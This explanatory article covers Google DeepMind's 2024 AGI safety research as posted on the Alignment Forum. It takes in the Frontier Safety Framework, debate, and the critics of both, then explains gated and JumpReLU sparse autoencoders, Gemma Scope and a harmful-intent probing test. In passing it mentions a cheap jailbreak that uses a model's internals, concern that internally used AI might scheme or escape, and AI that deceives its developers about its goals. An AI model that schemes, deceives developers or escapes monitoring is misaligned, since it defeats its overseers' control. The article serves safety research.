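# Google DeepMind's safety research on the Alignment Forum in 2024

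## The teams, the forum and the August 2024 summary

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, has an AGI Safety and Alignment team that studies how very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2024 the team presented much of its work on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

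The posts from that year deal mainly with mechanistic interpretability and debate. The team's mechanistic interpretability researchers, led by Neel Nanda, try to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. In 2024 they worked mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of parts that a person may be able to interpret. Other members of the team studied debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. In August the team posted a summary of all its recent work, including several projects that had disappointed the team.

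### The forum and the people who posted on it

The developers of LessWrong, an older discussion site, launched the Alignment Forum in 2018. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, only about 50 to 100 members could publish there without review, and working in alignment research was not enough to qualify. Outsiders can argue with members much more easily by commenting on LessWrong, where every forum post also appears, and members can promote good comments back to the forum. The founders hoped that fast publication and public voting would serve some of the functions of journals and peer review. The DeepMind researchers used the site partly to discuss papers they had published elsewhere, but they wrote the August summary for the forum's readers.

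In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe their team as the company's main one for technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The team was split into AGI Alignment, which contained the interpretability and oversight subteams, and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous abilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan also ran the larger organisation that included this team and Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models.

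The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size. When a reader asked for a headcount, Shah answered that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on whom one counts, and that the growth figures used one arbitrary way of counting. The estimate left out people working on present-day safety or on robustness to adversarial attacks.

Authorship overlapped a good deal. Shah and János Kramár co-authored both *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024), on SAEs, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024), on debate. The interpretability researchers also posted as a group, starting with short research notes that Nanda (2024) introduced in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*.

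Students wrote much of the related work on the forum. Many team members supervised scholars in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and Nanda's scholars alone had produced more than ten papers by August 2024. One of those papers showed how to jailbreak a model cheaply by using its internals. The summary counts such papers as collaborations. The main posts by the staff themselves were these:

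| Date in 2024 | Posted by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Nanda and the interpretability team | Progress update: short pieces of SAE research |
| 25 April | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated SAEs, a new SAE design |
| 8 July | Kenton and colleagues | Experiments on debate with weak judges |
| 19 July | Interpretability team | JumpReLU SAEs, a second new design |
| 20 August | Shah and colleagues | Summary of the whole team's work |

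The summary appeared on the Alignment Forum on 20 August 2024, though a copy on the team's Substack newsletter is labelled October 2024.

### Three bets

The summary covers 2023 and the first part of 2024, and names three "big bets": amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability.

The team uses "amplified oversight" for what most of the field calls "scalable oversight", methods that help a weaker supervisor judge a stronger AI. Developers train a model by rewarding the outputs they judge to be good, which stops working once nobody can assess the outputs. The team wanted supervision as close as possible to that of a human who completely understood why the AI produced its output, even if the AI had a broad range of superhuman abilities. Debate was its main candidate, although the first experiments had fallen short of what the theory predicted.

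Frontier safety dealt with the prior question of whether a given model could cause a catastrophe at all. Its central document was the Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, a company-wide procedure similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. As *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains, researchers first identify the ways a model could do severe harm, then determine the minimum capability it would need to play a part, which they call a Critical Capability Level. The first version set these levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For example, a model would reach the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

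The company then runs "early warning evaluations", tests that a model should pass some time before it reaches the critical level. It said it aimed to repeat them at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. When a model passes, the company draws up a plan to guard against theft of the model and misuse of its dangerous abilities.

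By August the team had run evaluations of this kind on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2, and published the results. It judged the Gemini 1.5 results sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. The company was assessing its own product, but outsiders could examine the evidence it published.

The summary makes a less direct case for interpretability, calling it a "potential enabler" of the other two bets. A tool that shows what a model computes might help testers find dangerous abilities and help trainers check for alignment. Most of the recent effort had gone into SAEs, including Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

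### Results that disappointed the team

This part of the summary lists projects that fell short, which is unusually useful because companies rarely publish such lists. Two of the projects were interpretability work that predates the SAEs. One was Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers know exactly what a compiled network does, so they can check whether an interpretability tool describes it correctly. Shah and colleagues report that few people used Tracr because the compiled networks look quite unlike trained ones. The team knew of this risk from the start but had hoped it would matter less.

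The other project, *Fact Finding*, tried to work out neuron by neuron how a language model recalls facts. The researchers suspected that the early layers compute facts in superposition, meaning that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. They did not find the mechanism, but they found more evidence of superposition and ruled out some simple hypotheses about recall. They advised later researchers to treat the early layers as merging several tokens (the word fragments a model reads) into one representation that depends little on the text before those tokens.

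Other interpretability projects from the same period went better. The team showed that techniques for tracing computations in small models also worked on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They explained much of how Chinchilla, after working out the answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter. The team also improved a shortcut for finding which components matter for a behaviour. The principled method needs a separate run of the model for each component, whereas the shortcut estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass.

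The team also studied grokking, in which a network reaches nearly perfect performance on its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly improves on data it has not seen. Their explanation was a scientific success because it correctly predicted several new phenomena. The researchers had hoped that understanding how training unfolds would make models safer, but they said this mostly did not happen, and they stopped investing in the area.

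The project on unsupervised knowledge discovery started from an idea that was popular in late 2022. If a language model contains only a few internal features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all, pick out the one that encodes the model's own beliefs, and use it to build an honest AI. The DeepMind researchers thought this was too optimistic. They set out to show that a model contains many truth-like features, including ones that track what other people believe. They did not fully show this, probably because their model was too weak to have such features. But they did find many prominent features that pass two standard tests for truth, because they give consistent answers to a statement and its negation, and give confident ones. Several discovery methods picked out these features by mistake, which makes the methods look unreliable, though the broader argument against the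 idea remained unproven.

### Two criticisms

Days after DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the document often uses the word "aim" and never "commit". It describes five levels of security and four levels of protection for deployed models, but does not tie any of them to a test result. If a model passes a warning test, the company promises only to write a response plan. Stein-Perlman found the testing plans reasonable, but also worried that AI the company uses internally to develop more AI might scheme or escape before any public release.

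Shah replied in the comments that the team preferred to try the framework and fix its problems before making commitments, and that it was already running the tests. The first version focused on misuse by people because that seemed likely to appear before misalignment. The August summary also acknowledges that the framework makes no commitments, explains that the science is immature, and adds that what matters is whether the work gets done. One reader objected that if nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, that is a better reason to delay building AGI than to delay making commitments, and that a company should be able to say exactly what would make it stop.

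Shah gave a fuller answer in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Shah argued that good practice changes too fast to specify in advance. A few years earlier, many people wanted to add alignment research to the text that models learn from, so that future models could help with that research. The prevailing view is now close to the opposite, because a model might learn from such text to play a malicious AI or get around safeguards. Shah also argued that commitments aren't binding. Anthropic's first policy was full of them, and later versions softened the language. Shah finds Google's more guarded statements easier to trust for that reason.

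The example about training data is a good argument against promising particular techniques. It is a much weaker argument against the demand for a stopping point, which a company could define by risk without specifying techniques. If written promises do not bind the company, outsiders need another way to find out whether the work is being done. Shah accepts this, and favours outside auditors with real access to the company or, failing that, careful public scorecards. Shah's favourite scorecard is Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch. The framework's only provision for such checks in May 2024 was a statement that the company was exploring outside evaluation.

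Later versions filled some of the gaps. Version 2, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dates to 4 February 2025, added the risk of an AI that deceives its developers about its goals and clarified which protections each level of danger calls for. Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that, under version 3, when a model reaches a relevant critical level, the company must review a detailed argument that it has made the risk manageable before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the rule also covers large-scale internal use, which partly addresses Stein-Perlman's worry about AI inside the company. An update in April 2026 added lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

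The second criticism came from a commenter on the August summary, who thought the team did too little practical work on models already in use. Attackers keep finding new ways to jailbreak chatbots, and each attack is a chance to build and test a better defence. The commenter thought a company with full access to its models and plenty of computing power should treat such work as its "bread and butter".

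A team member answered that DeepMind does a lot of practical work, mostly in other teams such as Gemini Safety, but seldom publishes it because it consists largely of implementing known techniques. The team member added that most of it has little bearing on misalignment, and that if the AGI team did only practical work, its research might slow down by a factor of about ten. Some was still worthwhile, in the team member's view, because it turns up problems that nobody would have thought of and because the team would one day have to put its own research into practice. But it should not be the team's main activity "at least while models are still not that capable".

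### The plan, and what came of it

The summary ends with a revision of the team's whole approach, which it describes as perhaps the team's most important project. It acknowledges that the three bets do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with the risk. Even with perfect oversight during training, a model could learn a goal that fits every training example and then pursue something unwanted in a new situation.

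Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, announced the result on 2 April 2025. The paper itself, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorts severe harms into four areas according to what drives them:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
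- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

The paper focuses on the first two. It argues that ordinary safety engineering is likely to handle most mistakes, and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that no developer can create alone.

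The plan includes the earlier bets. Against misuse, it is essentially the Frontier Safety Framework. Against misalignment, it has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using amplified oversight to judge its behaviour and choosing training situations so that good behaviour carries over to new ones. They also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as a security team would with an untrusted employee, in case training looks successful but the model misbehaves anyway, a concern raised in the summary. Interpretability supports both lines.

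The researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer measures that developers can add quickly to existing training methods over ones with stronger guarantees that might come too late. They also assume that AI abilities will not leap far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. Their approach depends heavily on this second assumption, because gradual progress would let the team test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. They write in the paper that if a single step led from chatbots to an AI that could replace all human work, the developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

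The condition in the reply about practical work no longer held by July 2026. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team is "fully in the midgame" and concentrates more on getting its work into production. Frontier Safety, once largely the team's own job, now involves many teams across Google. Monitoring has become a priority, especially of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and the team has helped build monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally. A newer group called Deep Alignment works with the Gemini developers on training current models. The team used to avoid such work because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks that today's models probably resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, and that progress on aligning today's models therefore has a good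 chance of carrying over to those later ones.

The change affects whom the team wants to hire. Shah told Wiblin that working out what to do was no longer the hard part. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves safety can interfere with any of the others. The team therefore now needs people who will build the obvious thing and get it into the product more than it did before.

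Farquhar and Shah (2026) say in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the 2025 plan has not changed much in outline, but that the focus on future systems has probably made the team late to some valuable work on present ones. Here they concede part of what the commenter had argued two years earlier, although the team still chooses its practical projects for what they might teach about more capable models.

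## How gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders work

*Fact Finding* encountered superposition, and SAEs are an attempt to undo it. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation. Superposition makes these numbers hard to interpret one at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of possible activations. There are far more of these directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and the concepts interfere with one another. The interference stays small because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

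If that is right, it should be possible to write any activation as a sum of a few directions from a long, fixed list. An SAE learns the list from examples. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each direction a feature, whether or not a person can tell what the direction stands for. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs rely on assumptions about how models store concepts, and that conclusions drawn from SAEs may be wrong if those assumptions are false. They think a short, accurate and readable description of an activation would still be useful.

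### The standard SAE and shrinkage

A standard SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a matrix, b and c are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. The decoder then adds up the features in proportion to their strengths to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x:

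x̂ = Df + c

The columns of the matrix D are the features. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ. A larger λ gives sparsity more weight relative to reconstruction error. Training also fixes the length of every feature at 1. Otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the features longer, without changing the reconstruction.

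Researchers want a low L0, the average number of features active on an input. But a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a slope to follow. The sum of the features' strengths has a slope, so it is used instead. The drawback is that it penalizes how strongly a feature is active as well as whether it is active.

Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength 1, and λ is 0.5. The SAE then minimises (1 − f)² + 0.5f. The loss is about 0.44 at its minimum, f = 0.75, and 0.5 at the correct value, f = 1, so training leads the SAE to underestimate the feature's strength. With a flat penalty of 0.5 for any active feature, f = 1 would be best, because its loss would be 0.5, compared with 1 for switching the feature off. Researchers call the underestimate shrinkage, and it makes the reconstruction worse without reducing the number of active features.

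### Testing the dictionary without the encoder

In April 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of the interpretability team, tested the two parts of the SAE separately. In a section of Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, he kept an SAE's learned dictionary but replaced the encoder with an existing algorithm, gradient pursuit, to compute new strengths for each activation.

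The algorithm starts with every feature off. At each step it finds the feature that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained and switches it on. It then adjusts the strengths of all the active features together to reduce the error, and sets any negative strength to zero. The number of steps determines how many features are active, so the researcher can choose L0 directly. Smith calls the approach inference-time optimisation.

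On a one-layer model, the search gave clearly better reconstructions than the original encoders at the same L0, and larger models showed similar results. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the search could not make just any dictionary reconstruct activations well. The original encoders were therefore not using some of what the SAEs had learned.

Smith also found that the best dictionary came from an SAE trained with about 99 active features, even for reconstructions that used far fewer. With 20 active features, for example, it beat the dictionary from an SAE trained to use 20. This suggests that a strong L1 penalty harms the features themselves as well as their strengths.

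Smith did not recommend the search as a replacement encoder. Its results closely matched the original encoder's for strongly active features but hardly matched at all for weak ones, and nobody knew whether the weak ones were noise. Anthropic had also raised the concern, in earlier work on SAEs, that a powerful search might find features the model never uses, since the model presumably cannot run such a search on its own activations.

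### The gated SAE

The standard encoder uses one set of numbers both to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are. Detection needs a penalty to limit the number of features, but the same penalty distorts the estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore separated detection from estimation.

A gate computes a score for each feature, p = E(x − c) + b, and turns it into a 1 if the score is positive and a 0 otherwise. A parallel path computes the strengths:

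m = ReLU(sE(x − c) + b′)

The SAE multiplies the two results, so a feature keeps its strength if its gate is open and gets zero if the gate is closed. Both paths use the same matrix E, but the strength path rescales each feature's score by a learned number s and has its own constants b′. Sharing the matrix means the gated design needs only two extra numbers per feature, whereas a separate matrix would double the size of the encoder. When the researchers tried separate matrices, the results were slightly worse.

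The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(p)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′(ReLU(p))‖²

The reconstruction term measures the error of the SAE's actual output, with no penalty on the strengths. The sparsity term applies the L1 penalty only to the gate's positive scores. The auxiliary term measures the reconstruction error when a frozen copy of the decoder, x̂′, uses those scores as strengths. Because the copy is frozen, this term trains the gate without altering the dictionary.

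In the forum comments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks asked why the auxiliary term was needed, since the gate's job is to pick features, not to supply good strengths. Shah answered that the gate's step from 0 to 1 has no slope, so the reconstruction term sends no signal back through it. Without the auxiliary term, only the sparsity term would train the gate, and the easiest way to satisfy that term is to switch every feature off. Marks accepted this but still disliked training the gate to do a task nobody wants it to do. Senthooran Rajamanoharan replied that ordinary SAEs already learn to detect features reasonably well from this same task, even though they shrink the strengths, and that better auxiliary tasks might exist.

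### How well it worked

The team tested gated SAEs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. Because of the auxiliary term, each training step requires up to 50% more compute, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to compensate (196,608 versus 131,072 at most sites).

To measure fidelity, the researchers ran the language model with x̂ in place of x and checked how much worse it predicted text. "Loss recovered" is 100% if the predictions are as good as with x, and 0% if they are as bad as when zeros replace x. In the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to) at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a standard SAE recovered 97.15% with an average of 27.8 active features, while a gated SAE recovered 97.14% with 12.3. At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for similar fidelity. They did better than standard SAEs at every site in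 Pythia, and at all but one of the sites in Gemma's residual stream and MLP outputs (MLPs are the layers' blocks of neurons).

However, some of the standard SAEs had trained badly. At layer 6 of Gemma's residual stream, fewer than 40% of their features were in use, so the gap there may reflect failed training as much as the design. The layer 20 comparison is fairer, because 88% of the standard SAE's features were in use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also concede that standard SAEs tend to activate many features very weakly, which raises L0 but adds little to the reconstruction. Deleting those weak activations might close part of the gap.

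Fixing shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement. The team took a trained standard SAE, froze its directions, and learned a correction to the strengths. This eliminated shrinkage, but the gated SAE kept most of its advantage. It must therefore have learned better directions as well, which fits Smith's finding about the L1 penalty.

Raters judged whether 342 features from Pythia and Gemma were interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They scored each feature 0 for no, 1 for maybe and 2 for yes. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, which the forum post gives as a gain of 0 to 13% of the two-point scale. The gain was concentrated in the MLP outputs, and gated features scored slightly lower in the residual stream. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*,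 the conference version of the paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, adds that all the raters were authors or their colleagues. The study is good evidence that the new design did not make features much harder to interpret, though it only weakly supports the claim that it made them easier to interpret.

### Two objections on the forum

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a number γ, which is 1 when reconstructions are the right size and less than 1 when they are too small. In the comments on the post presenting their paper, Marks showed that the formula for γ did not follow from its definition. Marks tried the simplest case, in which the true value is 1 and the SAE returns ½. In that case γ should be ½, but the formula gave 1/√3, or about 0.58.

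Marks then found a related mistake. The paper treated 1/γ as the best factor for rescaling the SAE's output to match x, but defined γ using the best factor for rescaling x to match the output. These factors are reciprocals only if x and the output point in exactly the same direction.

Rajamanoharan agreed with both points. The intended γ was based on rescaling the output and equals the mean of ‖x̂‖² divided by the mean of x̂·x. The faulty formula used the error left after the best rescaling in place of the original error. The two errors are equal when γ is 1, so the mistake made little difference to gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan posted corrected equations and a redrawn graph, which still showed shrinkage in the standard SAEs and almost none in the gated ones.

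Marks also wondered whether γ measured a real problem, since shrinking any reconstruction that points in slightly the wrong direction brings it closer to the target. Shah replied that this was why the team had not simply compared the lengths of x̂ and x. Some shrinking is the right response to an imperfect direction, and γ should measure only the extra shrinking that the L1 penalty causes.

Leo Gao, who was working on similar ideas at OpenAI, objected to the "loss recovered" measure. Its baseline replaces an activation with zeros, which damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this standard, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. The Gemma figures support the objection. The intact model has a prediction loss of 2.54, and replacing the layer 20 activations with zeros raises it to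 19.59. The gated SAE that recovers 97% leaves the loss at 3.03, which is substantially worse for a language model.

Nanda agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" and preferred to replace activations with their average. But Nanda argued that the choice did not affect the paper's main claim, because both kinds of SAE were on the same scale. Arthur Conmy, one of the lead authors, said they used zeros mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and that the revised paper would list the raw losses so readers could rescale them.

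Gao preferred to measure how much less computing power it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the one with the SAE inserted. Conmy thought this would take too many resources, because it requires knowing how smaller models perform. Gao answered that smaller models need few resources by comparison and often exist already. Nanda was right that the objection doesn't change the ranking of the two designs. The raw losses are the figures to use for judging how much of a model an SAE captures.

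### JumpReLU: learning the threshold directly

A gated encoder's two paths share a matrix, so the encoder is equivalent to a single path that uses JumpReLU instead of ReLU. JumpReLU returns zero for any score up to a threshold θ and leaves higher scores unchanged.

A toy example that Nanda contributed to the gated paper shows why this helps. Suppose a feature's score varies around 2 when its concept is present, and around 0 when it is absent, because other concepts interfere. With a cutoff at 0, ReLU switches the feature on half the time when the concept is absent. Raising the cutoff to 1 prevents most of these errors, but ReLU then returns the distance above 1, so a score of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the score of 2, but a score of 1.5 then comes out as 1, and 2.5 as 3. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 1 returns all three scores unchanged.

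Three months after the gated paper, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the gate and trained a separate threshold for each feature. They also replaced the L1 penalty with the quantity it had stood in for:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, so each one adds a fixed λ to the loss, as in the alternative version of the one-feature example. But a tiny change in a threshold usually switches no feature on or off. The loss on any single activation is therefore flat except for a sudden jump where a score crosses the threshold, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

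The researchers get around this with a straight-through estimator. The SAE still computes its output with the real step function, but the gradient calculation replaces that function's slope with an invented one, which is zero except in a narrow window around the threshold. They set the window's width to 0.001, after scaling the activations to a standard size.

The invented slope works because training averages over many activations. In a large batch, a few scores always lie close to the threshold, and moving it would switch those features on or off. The average loss therefore has a real slope even though the individual losses do not. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive it:

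(G − λ) × p(θ)

G is the average extra error from dropping the feature when its score is exactly at the threshold, and p(θ) measures how common such scores are. Training lowers the threshold if dropping the feature would add more error than the penalty λ it removes, and raises the threshold otherwise. In the one-feature example, keeping a feature of strength z removes z² of error but adds a penalty of 0.5, so the threshold settles where z² = 0.5, at about 0.71.

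Averaging the invented slopes over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of this real slope. If the window is too narrow, few scores fall inside it and the estimate is noisy. A window that is too wide biases the estimate. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds. The rest of the SAE is trained only to reconstruct, so nothing pushes the strengths down. The method needs no auxiliary term, so it takes less compute to train than the gated design.

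### JumpReLU against its rivals

By then, Gao and colleagues had also proposed TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring features on each token and zero out the rest. This sets L0 in advance and needs no sparsity penalty, but it uses the same number of features on every token, however simple or complicated. A commenter on the JumpReLU post called that "kind of wonky" and thought the learned threshold fixed one of TopK's biggest flaws by letting the number of active features vary.

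The team trained all three designs on Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features each, at three layers and three kinds of site. They measured fidelity by the plain increase in the model's prediction loss, which avoids Gao's objection. At any given L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than gated ones, and as faithful as TopK ones or slightly more so. Google DeepMind announced JumpReLU SAEs on the forum as "(narrowly) state of the art" and described a "mild improvement" in the paper. All the published comparisons use one model, although the researchers mention similar preliminary results on Pythia.

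Features from the three designs were about equally interpretable. Five raters scored 405 features and gave similar scores to each design. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions were slightly better for JumpReLU features than for gated ones. The test is lenient because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations. Even an untrained SAE scored above zero, though much lower than the trained ones.

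JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs, which largely avoid this problem. These very frequent features tend to be harder to interpret, especially when L0 is high. They make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 78 features. But 78 features that are each active on at least a tenth of tokens would supply about eight of the active features on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 is below 100.

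Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing the loss could discourage very frequent features, but they warned that JumpReLU might then lose its lead. Gated SAEs may already be close to the best possible without such features. If so, JumpReLU's better reconstructions come partly from features that are less informative to people.

In April 2024, the team called gated SAEs its preferred design. By July it was preparing to release hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs, the collection that became Gemma Scope. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares SAE features with individual neurons, also uses JumpReLU SAEs with the same learned threshold and L0 penalty.

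## What the sparse autoencoders could be used for

Faithful reconstructions and a low L0 are useful only if the features help with something else. The team made an early attempt to test whether they do in its April 2024 progress update, the collection of short pieces that also contained Smith's inference-time optimisation. Google DeepMind said these pieces, which included replications and negative results, were below its bar for a paper. It asked readers to treat them like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting, and expected some to be wrong.

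### Steering GPT-2 XL

Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested SAEs on steering, a practical task that is possible even with a small model. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. In 2023, Turner and colleagues made one for anger by running GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the words "Anger" and "Calm" and subtracting the "Calm" activations from the "Anger" activations. Adding this vector before layer 20 while the model processed a prompt beginning "I think you're" steered it towards angry completions.

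Conmy and Nanda measured success by the share of completions that contained at least one word from a list of angry words. They measured damage by adding the vector while the model read ordinary text and recording how badly the model predicted the next token. Larger multiples of the vector tend to increase both success and damage, so they compared the trade-off across many multiples. The word list was crude, and one completion that called the reader a fool counted as a failure.

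They then passed the activations for "Anger" through an SAE. Google DeepMind reports in the full version of the update that the strongest feature on the word's last token made up 16% of the total feature strength and clearly stood for anger. Adding this feature alone gave a better trade-off than adding the whole original vector, probably because much of that vector was unrelated to anger and only disrupted the model. The result was encouraging because the SAE was poor, and most of its features were dead, meaning they never activated.

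A second vector, for weddings, was the difference between the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE split it into mostly readable features, including several for weddings, one for words ending in "-ly", and some for the spaces that padded the prompts to equal length. But a vector built only from the features that looked relevant worked much worse than the original. Subtracting one full reconstruction from the other worked better, but still not as well as the original at medium strengths. Some of the most important features came from the end of the "do not" prompt, and the researchers could not explain why subtracting them helped so much.

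The SAE was more useful for editing the wedding vector than for rebuilding it. Conmy and Nanda improved the original vector by removing the two directions that represented padding spaces. A reader suggested that averaging over many pairs of prompts would cancel such irrelevant parts without an SAE, but the team had not tried this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SAE features can affect a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that steering a model requires an SAE.

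The other pieces dealt mostly with training and evaluating SAEs. Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that revives dead features by pulling them towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Senthooran Rajamanoharan noticed that the pull on each dead feature grew as the number of dead features fell, and corrected this by multiplying the term by the fraction of features that were dead. With this change, ghost grads worked about as well as the team's usual method, which periodically restarts dead features with new values.

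Smith tried SAEs on toy models with known true features. One model was so simple that SAEs usually recovered its features perfectly. Networks compiled with Tracr have no superposition, and compressing them into fewer dimensions tended to change what they computed.

Tom Lieberum used Gemini Ultra to explain SAE features. In one feature, it found a pattern that the researchers had missed, though they said they had looked for only 30 seconds. It was best at explaining features for single tokens, so automatic scoring might favour SAEs that learn those features at the expense of subtler ones.

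### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs on a modern model is expensive, and most earlier projects had covered a single layer. Some of the largest had also used proprietary models, so outsiders could not build on them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a much fuller set of SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. Outsiders can download both the model and the SAEs, so they can read and change the model's activations themselves.

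| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | Sites in each layer | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| 9B | All 42 | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| 27B | 3 of 46 | Residual stream | 131,000 |
| 9B, chat version | 3 of 42 | Residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |

A few layers of the two smaller models also have SAEs of other sizes, up to about a million features. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity. Because the SAEs cover every layer, researchers can trace a computation through the model, which they cannot do with SAEs at one layer.

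The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as recomputing them.

As in the JumpReLU comparisons, the team judged quality mainly by the increase in Gemma's prediction loss. It also compared the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0, but some of their features were narrower versions of features in smaller SAEs. Reconstructions were worst on a multilingual dataset, perhaps because the SAEs' training data was mainly English.

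Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Their list of open problems included whether SAEs find a model's true concepts and whether they can help, "compared to fair baselines", with practical tasks such as detecting jailbreaks.

### The harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted the results of such a comparison. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even one with an unfamiliar jailbreak. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation. Because it uses all the numbers, it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected that a probe using only a few SAE features would do this less and work better on new kinds of prompt.

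The 4,046 training examples came from two public datasets, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some into harmless tasks that kept the harmful text, such as counting its words. A further 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

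The researchers scored each probe by its probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and new examples of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 could fit the training data, but these probes did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

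Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on real chats, which might have put them at a disadvantage. The team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

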